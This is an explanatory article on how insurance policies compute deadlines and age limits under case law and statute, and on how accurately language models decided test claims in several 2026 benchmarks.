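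Query 4 in the study by Kant and colleagues concerns a fall abroad, with confirmation of the visit given after eight months. They answer that the policy does not apply, but the query gives no date for the fall. That answer is right on the contract wording if the fall happened in October, but if it happened in March, the policy was in effect and the insurer should pay. The query says the claimant "had given" the confirmation, which suggests that it came before the fall, but a claims department should ask for the date of admission before refusing the claim on the basis of that wording. OpenAI's o1-preview got this query wrong in one of its ten attempts to write the policy and claims as code, which Kant and colleagues attribute to ambiguity in how it had encoded the time conditions.

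Query 6 comes closer to testing whether a reader distinguishes the two deadlines. Proof of the visit arrives after six and a half months, past the deadline for the visit but within the deadline for proof. But the claimant was injured while skydiving, so the claim is not payable either way, and a system that merged the deadlines would still answer correctly. Query 7 involves a heart attack with proof supplied after two months, well before either deadline, and the claim is payable.

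### Counting months and days

Counting every month as 30 days can make timely actions look late. Six months from 1 January 2026 would become 180 days and end on 30 June, so a visit on 1 July would look late. Seven months would end on 30 July, so a confirmation sent on 31 July would look late, although the policyholder had until 3 August.

New York counts calendar months. Under the rule on the New York State Senate's *Month, computation* page, a period of months ends on the same day of the month as it started, or on the last day of the final month if that month is too short. With an effective date of 31 August 2026, the wellness visit is due by 28 February 2027, a Sunday, and the confirmation by 31 March. A program that calculates the second deadline by adding one month to the first will get 28 March, which is three days early.

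English law has a similar rule, which the House of Lords applied against a tenant in *Dodds v Walker* (1981). The landlord gave notice on the last day of a 30-day month, and the tenant had four months to respond. The tenant responded on the 31st of the fourth month, presumably thinking that the period ran from month-end to month-end, but it had ended on the 30th, so the response was a day late. According to the House of Lords judgment, one of the judges in the court below had thought it was just in time. People still litigate over single days, as in the Upper Tribunal appeal *London Borough of Waltham Forest v Great House (Buildings) Limited*, which concerned whether a six-month limit had expired on 20 or 21 March 2024.

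Under New York law, a period of days counted from an event excludes the day of the event, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Construction Law Section 20*. A policyholder with 20 days from an admission on 1 May therefore has until 21 May.

Calculating how long something has lasted is slightly different from calculating when a deadline falls. In *Pacitti Jones v Claire O'Brien* (2005), Scotland's Court of Session thought that an employee who started on 23 July 1984 had completed a year on 22 July 1985, because the first day was a day of employment. On that reasoning, a one-year policy that begins on 1 January ends on 31 December. But the hospital cash policy lasts "one year from that date", so a policyholder admitted on the following 1 January could argue that the first day doesn't count and the policy still covers them that day.

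The policy ends at midnight, US Eastern time, on the last day of the term. "Midnight" could mean the start or the end of that day, although the end is more natural. The time zone matters because the cover is worldwide. If the term ends on 31 December, a patient admitted in Tokyo at 9 a.m. on 1 January is still covered, because it is 7 p.m. on 31 December in New York. The hospital's paperwork will show 1 January. It may also use a different date format, and a system that reads 04/05/2026 as 5 April when the hospital meant 4 May will get the admission date wrong by about a month before it applies any rule.

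### Waiting periods, look-back periods and other windows

A waiting period delays cover for certain losses. New York's standard health clauses include one for a policy that lapses over an unpaid premium and is then reinstated. Accidents after the reinstatement date are covered at once, but sickness is covered only if it begins "more than ten days after such date". If the policy is reinstated on 1 March, the sickness must begin on 12 March or later. Cover depends on when the sickness began, so a patient who starts coughing on 9 March and goes into hospital with pneumonia on 14 March is not covered, even though the admission comes after the waiting period.

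Look-back periods count backwards from the start of cover. A policy might exclude any illness the policyholder was treated for in the 12 months before cover started. First symptoms, diagnosis and treatment can be years apart, so the choice of which date to use often decides the claim. Under New York's standard clauses, if a loss begins more than two years after the policy was issued, the insurer can't refuse payment on the ground that the condition existed before cover started, unless the policy excludes that condition by name or specific description.

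Under a survival period, the insurer pays only if the person lives for a stated time. The life insurance rider in *Scott v. Nat'l Travelers Life Ins. Co* (1969) covered a child who was "at least 14 days old" at death. A baby born on 26 May 1966 died on 8 June, and the insurer refused to pay because it counted only 13 completed days. North Dakota's Supreme Court counted the day of birth as the first day, which made 8 June the fourteenth, and added that the insurer could have required 14 full days in the rider. A program that used ordinary date subtraction would have calculated 13 days and denied the claim.

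Some accident policies have the opposite requirement. The motor policy in *Lloyds Bank, Ltd. v. Eagle Star Insurance Company, Ltd* (1951), an English case, paid £1,000 if an injury caused death "within ninety days of the occurrence of such injury". The period runs from the injury, so a death 91 days later falls outside the clause.

The periods for giving notice and proof of a loss can start from different events in the same policy. Under the New York clauses, notice is due within 20 days of the date the loss occurs or begins. Proof of a single loss is due within 120 days of the loss. If the policy makes periodic payments while a loss continues, proof is due within 90 days of the end of the period for which the insurer is liable. A daily hospital benefit probably counts as a periodic payment, so the notice period would start at admission and the proof period at discharge. If late proof was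 unavoidable, the deadline is extended by up to a year, or longer if the policyholder lacked legal capacity.

Under the New York clauses, a policyholder cannot sue until 60 days after supplying written proof, or more than three years after that proof was due. Because the three years run from the due date and not from the insurer's refusal, a slow investigation uses up part of them. The hospital cash policy has the same 60-day wait, but its three-month limit for arbitration starts on the day the parties "are unable to settle" their dispute. No document marks that day, which might be the date of the refusal letter or of the last fruitless email, and the claim could depend on which date a system enters.

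### "Over 80" and "80 or over"

The hospital cash policy excludes people whose age is "equal to or greater than 80". The 78-year-old in Query 2 is therefore covered, and age does not exclude the 79-year-old in Query 6 or the 75-year-old in Query 7. The exclusion starts on the 80th birthday. Kant and colleagues shorten the condition to "age > 80" in one passage. In code that works with whole years, that change would cover people until they turn 81.

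Courts have disagreed for almost a century about what "over" a given age means. In *Wilson v. Mid-Continent Life Ins. Co* (1932), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma considered an accident policy that did not cover anyone "over the age of 65 years". Elias Wilson had died in a collision with a train nearly eight months after turning 65. The court held that people ordinarily count age in whole years, so Wilson would not have been over 65 until turning 66, and the insurer had to pay. An Arkansas court, in a decision in the Caselaw Access Project, later applied the same reasoning to a rule against hiring firefighters "over 31".

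The Michigan Supreme Court took the opposite view in a case reported as *271 N.W. 749* (1937). The policyholder had died at 60 years, 2 months and 10 days, under a clause excluding anyone "over the age of 60 years". The court reasoned that the policyholder was over 60 just as a person who weighs 175 pounds is over 100 pounds. It also declined to read the clause against the insurer, because a statute had prescribed the wording. Both readings are reasonable English, so a model can't determine the right one from the policy alone. It also needs information about which state's law applies and whether the insurer chose the wording.

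Insurers add to the confusion by describing the same age limit in two ways. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5593813*, a British complaint about the permitted length of a trip, the policy's limit applied to anyone "71 years or older", but the insurer described it as a limit for those over 70. The two descriptions match on Oklahoma's reading but differ by up to a year on Michigan's. In *DRN-5546814*, a travel policy covered people "aged 64 and under", while the online sales process told buyers to check the policy if they were over 65. A customer of exactly 65 could conclude that the prompt didn't apply and buy a policy that didn't cover them. The ombudsman still upheld the refusal of the claim, because the prompt should have led the couple in this case to check the terms, but thought it fair to refund the premium.

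Under an old common-law rule, a person reaches an age on the day before the birthday. *Some oddities of the law on age* (Pollard, 2020) traces the rule to the principle that the law ignores fractions of a day. A person completes a year of life at the end of the day before the birthday, and if parts of a day don't count, that whole day belongs to the new age. In 1918 an English judge held that an army captain who died the day before his 25th birthday had reached 25 and could inherit under a will. Parliament ended the rule in England and Wales for birthdays after 1 January 1970. The US government still uses it for pensions. In an example in the Social Security Administration's *Point at Which a Particular Age is Attained* (2026), a person born on 1 January 1962 reaches 65 on 31 December 2026.

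Under the old rule, someone born on 2 May 1946 would be too old for the hospital cash policy to cover a hospitalization on 1 May 2026. The contract has no provision on this. A court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably use the birthday itself, as almost any customer would expect.

### Whose age, and when?

The hospital cash policy applies its limit to the policyholder's age "at the time of the hospitalization". This is clear for a short stay, but someone admitted at 79 might turn 80 during the stay. The limit could apply to their age at admission, which would leave the whole stay covered, or to their age on each day, which would stop a daily benefit on their birthday.

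Other policies test age when cover begins, and the limit can apply to someone other than the customer. An Australian travel policy excluded losses caused by the illness of "any person" aged 81 or over when the customer became eligible for cover. The customer cancelled a trip to Japan after their mother, aged 96, had a stroke, and lost $10,198. According to *AFCA allows claim denial after family illness thwarts holiday plan*, the customer had assumed that the limit applied to travellers. Australia's financial complaints authority upheld the refusal because the policy used "you" for people it covered and "any person" for everybody else. A system that compared the limit with the policyholder's date of birth would have paid this claim.

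A third possibility is that the limit takes effect at renewal. Harry English gave an insurer the correct date of birth and bought accident cover at 64. The insurer billed English for another year after the 65th birthday, accepted the $12.50 payment, and then refused an $800 claim because English was over 65. It later sent English two more renewal notices. In *English v. National Casualty Co* (1940), the Ohio Court of Appeals found for the insurer. The dissenting judge called the arrangement "heads I win and tails you lose" and noted that Nebraska's highest court had decided an identical case the other way.

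Several states have since dealt with this by statute. In New York, if a policy's age limit would end cover during a period for which the insurer has accepted a premium, cover continues until the end of that period. The same applies if the insurer accepts a premium after the limit has passed. The Arizona Legislature's *Age limit* and the Maine Legislature's *Age limit* contain almost identical provisions.

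This could leave the hospital cash policy's age exclusion with almost no effect. The policyholder pays for the whole year at signing. If they turn 80 in June and go into hospital in September, they get nothing under the contract, but the New York statute appears to keep them covered until the year ends. The statute applies to any provision that sets an end date for cover "as an age limit or otherwise". The insurer could argue that its clause is an exclusion and sets no such date, but an exclusion that begins on the 80th birthday has the same result. None of the nine sample claims involves anyone over 79, so this doesn't affect the study's answers.

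The age clause is also poorly drafted. Because it sits in a list of causes, a system that converted the list mechanically might decide that an 84-year-old's injuries arose out of a car crash, not out of being 84, and pay the claim. New York also requires an age limit on coverage to appear on the policy's first page. A separate sentence there would solve most of these problems: "We pay no benefit for a hospital stay that begins on or after your 80th birthday." That wording specifies whose age counts, what the limit is and when to apply it, although the New York statute could still override it.

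### Wrong dates of birth

Under the hospital cash policy, any misrepresentation cancels the cover, which appears to include giving an incorrect age. Under New York's optional clause on misstated age, the insurer instead pays whatever benefit the premium would have bought at the correct age. Suppose a policyholder gives their age as 68 and pays $500 for a benefit of $200 a day. If they were really 72, and $500 buys only $160 a day at that age, a four-day stay pays $640 instead of $800. If the policy would not have covered them at their correct age, the New York statute limits the insurer's liability to refunding the premiums for the period without cover.

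Insurers can usually make the age adjustment even after the deadline for challenging a policy has passed. Faegre Drinker's *Age Adjustment Not a Contest* describes a court decision that allowed this and cited numerous earlier rulings. The insurer is applying a term of the policy rather than trying to get out of the policy.

If a file contains two different birth dates, the system should not treat this as proof that the policyholder misstated anything. A clerk may have mistyped one, or the insurer may have had the right date and ignored it. In *DRN-4365973*, a British customer supplied a date of birth, passed medical screening for travel insurance and received the policy documents. The day before the trip, the seller cancelled the policy because it did not cover travellers over 70. It is far better to use automation to check age limits at the time of sale than at the claim, although the ombudsman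 in the case of the couple with the worthless policy found that insurers have no duty to check at the time of sale.

### When may insurers use age?

Insurance is one of the few businesses that can openly treat customers differently because of their age. In the United Kingdom, the Equality Act 2010 exempts financial services from its general ban on age discrimination, but an insurer that considers age when assessing risk must use relevant information from a source it can reasonably rely on. In *DRN-5288692*, the ombudsman accepted that insurers can use age in "designing, pricing and offering" their products and rejected a complaint about an upper age limit. In *DRN-4916717*, a customer complained of ageism after their insurer withdrew winter sports cover and shortened the permitted trips once they were over 65. The ombudsman service's investigator considered this a reasonable commercial decision.

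American rules depend on the product. Federal law lets insurers charge older adults up to three times as much as younger ones for comprehensive individual health cover, but New York doesn't allow this. Policies that pay a fixed sum for a hospital stay fall outside the federal rule but are still subject to Section 4224 of New York's Insurance Law. That section, reproduced in Big I New York's *4224 Rebating*, forbids unfair discrimination between individuals "of the same class" in premiums, benefits, policy terms or "in any other manner whatsoever". An insurer can therefore have age classes but must treat the people within each class alike.

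Applying an age clause means comparing two dates. Under the hospital cash policy, claimants aged 78 and 38 are both below the limit of 80, and their ages should not otherwise affect whether they are covered. Yet age can easily influence other judgments in a claim. A handler or a model might treat the older claimant as more likely to be hiding an illness, require more evidence of the wellness visit, or attribute a fall to frailty. Attributing the fall to frailty wouldn't matter under this policy, which covers both sickness and accidents, but it could lead an insurer to refuse a valid claim under a policy that covers only accidents.

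Age is sometimes legitimate evidence. A doctor deciding whether a minor stumble could have broken a hip would want to know the patient's age. But that judgment is about one patient's bones and is supported by a scan or medical history, unlike a general expectation that old people fall because they are ill. An insurer can reduce the risk of a model relying on that expectation by calculating age in ordinary code and giving the model that assesses the cause only the result, such as "under the limit". This works imperfectly because medical records contain many other clues to a patient's age. The insurer can also run the same claim twice, with two birth dates that both put the patient under 80, and check whether anything changes apart from the age calculation.

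## How accurate are language models at deciding claims?

In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test by researchers at Fudan and Nanjing universities in China, six language models correctly decided whether to pay in 74 to 80% of claims. They got both the decision and the amount right less often. Insurance experts did much better on a sample of the same claims. Models scored higher in other 2026 tests, but mostly on narrower tasks and on claims where they were given every relevant fact.

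### Whole claims, from file to payment

*InsClaimBench* contains 3,780 invented claims: 1,265 for cars, 1,250 for property, 627 for critical illness and 638 for medical expenses. Claims experts and language models extracted rules from policies, insurance law and professional knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote claim files in which each rule had a known answer, and expert-designed formulas used those answers to calculate the correct decision and payment.

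Each rule is a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether the event fell within the insurance period or whether an exception restores excluded cover. There are 86,656 of these judgments, or about 23 per claim. They feed into three larger questions, called modules: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and why, and whether the policy covers it. The insurer pays only if all three answers favour the claimant.

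Working out how much to pay takes a further calculation. In the researchers' example, a patient submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 of it, and the patient has already received 10,000 in other compensation, which leaves 12,000. The policy reimburses half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the benefit is 7,000 yuan. If the insurer has already advanced 1,000, it still owes 6,000.

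The table gives the main results. The last column is a calculation from the rule accuracy, explained below.

| Model | Right decision | Right decision and amount | Individual rules right | Every rule in the claim right | Every rule right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05% | 69.72% | 95.48% | 36.90% | 35% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29% | 73.15% | 94.58% | 31.96% | 28% |
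| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46% | 69.21% | 87.13% | 26.51% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64% | 64.88% | 91.85% | 26.43% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19% | 64.26% | 89.31% | 14.68% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23% | 47.54% | 91.48% | 15.03% | 13% |

Kimi-K2.6 made the most correct decisions but ranked fifth when the amount also had to be right, while Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from third to first. An amount counted as right if it was within one yuan or 0.01% of the correct figure, whichever was larger. A correct refusal needs no calculation, so the gap between the two columns comes almost entirely from claims that the model rightly agreed to pay but miscalculated. Payments calculated by the weakest model, Qwen3.5-27B, were off by an average of 29%.

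All six models did worst on medical expense claims, deciding between 65.05% and 73.51% of them correctly. Kimi-K2.6 decided 86.80% of car claims correctly but only 69.91% of medical ones. A health insurer that relied on the model's overall score would greatly overestimate its accuracy on medical claims.

Four claims experts, working in two pairs, checked about a tenth of the claim families without seeing the answers. They matched the reference decision in 96.79% of cases and the reference amount in 96.32%. This supports the answer key and gives a human score to compare with the models' scores. The comparison favours the experts, though, because they had the original rules and the calculation rules, while the models decided from the claim file without the text of the individual rules.

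On individual rules, the experts matched the answer key 93.99% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.6-Sol. Yet they reportedly got every rule right in 92.46% of claims, compared with the model's 36.90%. Both expert figures can be true only if the experts got around four-fifths of the rules wrong in the remaining claims. That would be strange for professionals, so the 92.46% figure may be unreliable. The figures for decisions and amounts don't have this problem.

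### How small errors add up

GPT-5.6-Sol's 95.48% accuracy on individual rules sounds incompatible with getting every rule right in only 36.90% of claims, but simple multiplication explains the drop. The model made about one mistake in every 22 judgments, and the average claim required 22.9 judgments, so it made about one mistake per claim. If the mistakes fall independently of each other, the chance that a claim contains none is:

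**0.9548^22.9 ≈ 0.35**

That is very close to the observed figure. To get every rule right in 95% of claims, a model would need to be about 99.8% accurate on each rule, which means one mistake in roughly 450 judgments.

A model is less likely to make a mistake on a shorter contract. The hospital cash policy needs about a dozen checks, including the premium, the wellness visit, the four excluded activities and the policyholder's age. At GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy, a model would get all twelve right about 57% of the time.

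Some of the other models got every rule right in far more claims than this calculation predicts. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it predicts about 4% of claims, but the actual figure was 26.51%, so the model's mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer claims. It misjudged one property rule in 76.56% of cases, and Qwen3.8-Flash failed on the same rule almost as often. Guessing would be wrong only half the time, so probably either the models misread the rule in a consistent way or the rule is badly worded.

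GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 95% accuracy but got one property rule, C07, wrong in 44% of relevant cases, which is little better than a coin toss. Under C07, the model must decide whether an expense falls under a contractual exclusion. For example, a policy might pay to repair a flooded kitchen but exclude the cost of improving it. If C07 applied to all 1,250 property claims, it would account for 550 mistakes, or about one in seven of all the model's rule errors.

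### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Most rule errors in *InsClaimBench* did not lead to a wrong decision. In 48.20% of all claims, GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged at least one rule but still decided correctly whether to pay. Kimi-K2.6 did so in 67.49% of claims, although it had the best decision score.

This can happen because one good reason is enough to refuse a claim. Suppose an 84-year-old volunteer firefighter with the hospital cash policy suffers burns while fighting a fire. A model that overlooks the age limit will still refuse the claim because of the firefighting exclusion. Errors in calculating the payment can also cancel out. For the 24,000-yuan bill, a model that wrongly halved the whole 12,000 and also forgot the 1,000 advance would still get the correct payment of 6,000.

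GPT-5.6-Sol also got every rule right but the decision wrong in 5.05% of claims. Its decision was correct in about 86% of the claims where it made no rule errors, and in about 76% of the rest. The difference is surprisingly small, but the researchers asked for the rule judgments and the decision in separate requests, so the model didn't have its rule answers when it decided. The results therefore show that its answers were inconsistent with each other, but not how it reached the decision.

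All six models scored lowest on the module about what happened and why, with accuracy between 70.21% and 75.58%. GPT-5.6-Sol scored above 91% on the other two modules. The experts scored highest on this module, at 97.61%. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers sorted the rules. In their worked example, this module includes whether a waiting period applies and whether the expenses were necessary. A model that hadn't seen the rule texts could reasonably have treated a waiting period as a matter of coverage.

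The effect on decisions fits that explanation. When GPT-5.6-Sol got this module wrong, its final decision was also wrong in 42.25% of cases, compared with 62.63% for errors about eligibility and 59.05% for errors about coverage. Causation is probably still difficult for models, as the case of the police officer bitten by their son showed, but the module score likely exaggerates the problem.

### What happens when one fact changes

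Each of the 375 base claims in *InsClaimBench* comes with about nine variants. Each variant changes selected facts to reverse the answer to one rule and keeps the unrelated evidence the same. An equivalent change for the hospital cash policy would be to make a 78-year-old policyholder 81. A model that understands the claim should then change only the answers that depend on age.

The models often missed the consequences of a change. When the correct answer for a module changed, models that had judged it correctly in the base claim got the new answer wrong between 28.57% (Gemini-3.8-Flash) and 39.98% (Qwen3.5-27B) of the time. Models handled individual rules better. When the correct answer changed, GPT-5.6-Sol was right in both versions 84.22% of the time for rules and 67.71% for modules.

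Models sometimes calculated the wrong payment even after judging the changed rules correctly. They got the variant's amount wrong in 8.69 to 18.89% of the pairs in which they had judged every changed rule correctly in both versions and calculated the right amount for the base claim. Some of these errors were on variants whose correct amount had not changed.

In a smaller group of pairs, a module's answer changed but the correct payment stayed the same, as can happen when something else already defeats the claim. Among the pairs where each model got both payments right, Gemini-3.8-Flash misjudged a changed module in 37 of 135, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 100 of 147. An insurer that audited only the payments would have missed all of these errors.

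These pairs test understanding better than a single score does, because a model can't do well on them just by learning what a typical refused claim looks like. They also resemble real claims, where a corrected admission date or a second medical report may arrive after a model has summarised the file or recommended a decision. The insurer then needs to know whether the new fact will change the answer.

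### Unmet conditions and exceptions

Liu and colleagues asked eight models to approve or deny 2,621 test claims, giving them the full text of the policy for each one, about 10,000 tokens on average. DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate, at 0.82, and the others scored between 0.73 and 0.79. About two-thirds of the claims should be denied, so a program that denied every claim would score 0.66. DeepSeek-R1 made a little more than half as many errors as that program would.

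When Liu and colleagues withheld the policy text from the top three models, the models' accuracy fell to 0.62 or 0.63, slightly below the accuracy of denying every claim.

The test includes four kinds of claim, and the results differ sharply between them.

| Facts of the claim | Correct decision | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions met, no exclusion applies | Approve | 88% | 93% |
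| A condition of cover is not met | Deny | 71% | 64% |
| Conditions met, but an exclusion applies | Deny | 82% | 71% |
| A condition is not met and an exclusion applies | Deny | 85% | 78% |

All eight models did worst on claims where a condition of cover was not met and no exclusion applied. A reader can spot an exclusion by finding a particular fact, such as a drunk or unlicensed driver, but spotting an unmet condition means noticing that the facts fall short of what the policy requires, even though the claim may sound deserving.

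One claimant in the study had very poor eyesight, with a best corrected acuity of 0.03 in both eyes and a visual field radius of 10 degrees. The policy defined total blindness as acuity below 0.02 or a field radius of less than 5 degrees, so the claimant didn't qualify. The model approved the claim on the grounds that the claimant depended entirely on others for care and could not work, which fit a general description of total disability. It never compared the two measurements with the thresholds. A few lines of ordinary code would have caught the error once someone had identified the right clause.

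GPT-5.1 wrongly denied 7% of valid claims and wrongly approved about 30% of invalid ones. DeepSeek-R1's errors were more balanced, at 12% and 21%. On this evidence, an insurer that used either model without checks would have a higher rate of false approvals than of false denials.

Exceptions reduced accuracy by 12.42% to 18.88%, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative declines, but it makes little difference. DeepSeek-R1's drop of 15.62% would mean about 70% accuracy on claims with exceptions if the figure is in points, and about 72% if it is relative.

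The models also had trouble with long chains of reasoning. The share of the correct explanation that DeepSeek-R1 supplied fell from about 0.87 when the explanation required two points to 0.54 when it required eight. GPT-5.1 covered more of the explanation than any other model, but only 40% of the clauses it cited were relevant. A claims handler checking its citations would spend much of the time reading irrelevant clauses.

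Three insurance experts reviewed 200 of the test claims and found the answer key's verdict fully supported in 94.5% of them. A perfect reader of the policies might therefore score only around 95%, so the models' true error rates could be a few points lower than the measured ones.

### When a fact is missing

Liu and colleagues included every necessary fact in their claims. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what happens when a necessary fact is missing. They used the rules that South Korea's national health insurance applies to 74 drug treatments for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. For each treatment, they wrote one case that qualified for reimbursement, one that did not, and one that nobody could decide because the file lacked a required fact.

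The drug topotecan, for example, qualifies as a second treatment for recurrent cervical cancer. If the file lists it as the patient's first treatment, the claim fails. If the file doesn't show which treatment it is, the correct answer is "undeterminable", an option defined in the models' instructions.

Overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 was correct on about 95% of the 148 cases with a definite answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on about 98%. But GPT-5.4 recognised only 44.6% of the undeterminable cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, recognised 70.3%. In almost all the failures, the model declared the patient eligible.

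Seo and colleagues attributed 196 of the 235 errors to models filling in missing information. The models often assumed that an unmentioned condition was satisfied, although their instructions ruled this out. Kant and colleagues, by contrast, had told their models to make that assumption.

The models found it especially hard to spot a missing fact when it related to a condition outside the drug's main entry. Some conditions appeared only in a subheading, and one that limited certain drugs to designated hospitals was only in a footnote. Uterine cancer had some of the most complicated rules, with up to 11 conditions for a treatment, and the six models together recognised 16.7% of its undeterminable cases.

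When the researchers explained the structure of the guidelines and told the models to check each condition in turn, no model's accuracy improved significantly. Converting the guidelines from PDF to plain text lowered accuracy, by more than ten percentage points for each of two Claude models. Insurers often make this conversion when they prepare documents for an AI system, so they should test a model with policies in the format it will receive.

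The cases were much tidier than real medical records, because the models received a short list of facts and didn't have to find them in doctors' notes. The test also treated any missing fact as decisive, but a doctor might reasonably infer that a patient with no record of earlier treatment had not had any. Two of the three researchers work for a health care AI company but have no financial ties to the companies whose models they tested.

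In South Korea, the hospital may bear the cost of a false approval, because the national insurer reviews claims after treatment and can refuse to reimburse the drug. The drug typically costs the equivalent of $2,200 to $4,400 per cycle. A model that assumes a missing fact is favourable gives nobody a reason to ask for it before treatment starts.

### Results for newer models

Newer models can get very high scores when the facts are complete and the rules are short. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on an invented construction policy with an unusually long chain of exceptions. The policy never covers the cost of fixing a defective part, but it does cover damage that the defect causes to other property. It excludes damage done only to reach the defect, except on projects worth at least £100 million. That exception doesn't apply if the defect was in the design,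 unless the project is worth at least £500 million.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 decided 56 of 58 scenarios correctly. In one of its mistakes, it refused cover for access damage caused by a design defect on a project worth exactly £500 million, although it accepted the same claim at £800 million. When the researchers repeated the test in April with 16 extra scenarios, the model, with the same name and prompt, got all 74 right. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 also got every scenario right, while the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini got nine wrong.

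Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a rule engine as an alternative to deciding such questions with an LLM. They had a commercial reason to find failures, so the models' perfect scores are more convincing than they would be from a model's developer. But one of the researchers, who is not a lawyer, wrote the scenarios, and no construction insurance specialist validated them. The models also received the facts as labelled data, such as the project's value and the type of defect. When the researchers added 20 harder scenarios, one of four model configurations got them all right and the other three missed the same edge case.

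These results qualify the earlier finding about exceptions, because the strongest models can now follow several layers of them if someone has already extracted the facts. The low scores on *InsClaimBench*, which gave models a complete claim file, probably have more to do with finding the facts and tracking many rules at once than with layered exceptions.

The most recent results come from Coverage Cat, a company in the insurance business. *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?* tested 12 models on 240 fictional tasks, and its latest additions date from 4 November 2026. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 each completed all 48 tasks in the main ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna completed 47.

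These 48 tasks concern buying insurance. The model must gather the required facts about a household, compare offers, choose one the household is eligible for, and apply only with the customer's consent. Some tasks include a cheaper offer whose requirements the household doesn't meet. Other parts of the test cover reading policy documents and noticing missing facts. No task requires a model to establish what caused a loss, apply an exclusion to a disputed event or calculate a payment, so a perfect score is little evidence that a model can decide claims accurately.

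The tasks also have limited variety, since they all derive from eight rule templates. AI wrote both the scenarios and the answers, and no independent insurance expert reviewed them. Even 48 successes on unrelated tasks would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and the uncertainty is greater here because many of the tasks share a template.

Some of the low scores are misleading too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed only 33 of the 48 tasks, but it gave the correct values in all 48 and failed the other 15 because its output had the wrong format. In a follow-up with a more specific format, it passed 95 of 96 attempts.

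When Coverage Cat repeated a set of harder tasks, some with missing facts, five models passed every attempt: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. This is an encouraging sign for claims work, because these models may be better at noticing missing facts than those in the Korean study. But noticing a blank in an insurance application is easier than realising that a footnote in a coverage guideline requires a fact the file doesn't contain.

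*An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026) describes a test of insurance knowledge with more than 39,000 questions, many from professional exams and regulations. The highest score reported here, 90.14, came from a specialised model built by Ant Group, the Chinese company that also designed the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.23. The result suggests that training on insurance material helps, but a good exam score doesn't establish that a model can work out the correct payment from a claim file.

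### How far the results apply to real claims

All the tests described so far use invented cases. *InsClaimBench* checked whether its results depended on GPT-5.6-Sol having written the files. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote them instead, decision accuracy changed by no more than 1.09 percentage points for any model and type of insurance, so GPT-5.6-Sol is unlikely to have benefited from reading its own prose. The check doesn't show that the files are realistic, because both models wrote evidence to establish a known answer. Real files contain contradictory dates, missing pages and statements from people who have a reason to slant them.

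In *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner (2025) tested models on summaries of real external appeals in New York and California, in which an independent reviewer reconsiders a health insurer's denial. GPT-4o-mini predicted the outcome correctly 53% of the time, about the same as always predicting that the denial would stand. A small model trained on such cases reached 74%. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the summaries were too short for anyone to decide the appeals properly and GPT-4o-mini is now far behind the best models.

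Handling a whole case is harder than answering a question about it. In *χ-Bench*, Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work through simulated cases using the software and written procedures of a health insurer. One set of 25 tasks concerned utilization management, in which the insurer decides whether to approve a proposed treatment. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 41.3% of its attempts.

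That figure is not comparable with the scores for decisions alone, because an attempt failed if the agent got any required step wrong. Across all the types of work in the study, the largest group of failures, at 35.4%, involved medical or procedural judgment. In 23.3% of failures the agent never took a required final action, and in 13.2% it misread the policy criteria. When an agent running GPT-5.5 had to handle all 25 utilization management cases in one session, its success rate fell from 32.0% to 2.7%. An insurer could avoid that drop by starting a new session for every claim.

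However, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which did so well in Coverage Cat's test, are newer than the models in *InsClaimBench* and would probably score higher. None of the six models in *InsClaimBench* is from Anthropic, and half are "Flash" models, a label that developers usually give to faster and cheaper versions. Better instructions might also raise scores, since the models decided claims without the list of rules that the experts had.

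An insurer's error rate depends on its mix of claims, so even a perfectly realistic test would not measure it directly. About two-thirds of the claims written by Liu and colleagues should be denied, whereas most insurers receive far more valid claims than invalid ones. If GPT-5.1 decided 1,000 claims, 900 of them valid, and made errors at the same rates as in that study, it would wrongly deny 63 valid claims and correctly deny about 70 invalid ones. Overall accuracy would rise to about 91%, but nearly half of the people denied would have been entitled to payment.

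## What do models do with ambiguous wording, and do they answer the same way twice?

Each test claim in the last section was meant to have a single correct answer, but real policies sometimes contain wording that two careful readers understand differently. When both readings are reasonable, courts usually adopt the one that favours the policyholder. Lawyers call this rule contra proferentem ("against the one who puts forward") because it counts unclear wording against the party that drafted it.

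The insurer writes the policy and could have worded it more clearly, while the customer can normally only accept or refuse it. Colorado courts read a policy as a person of ordinary intelligence would and usually resolve any remaining doubt about coverage for the policyholder, according to *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

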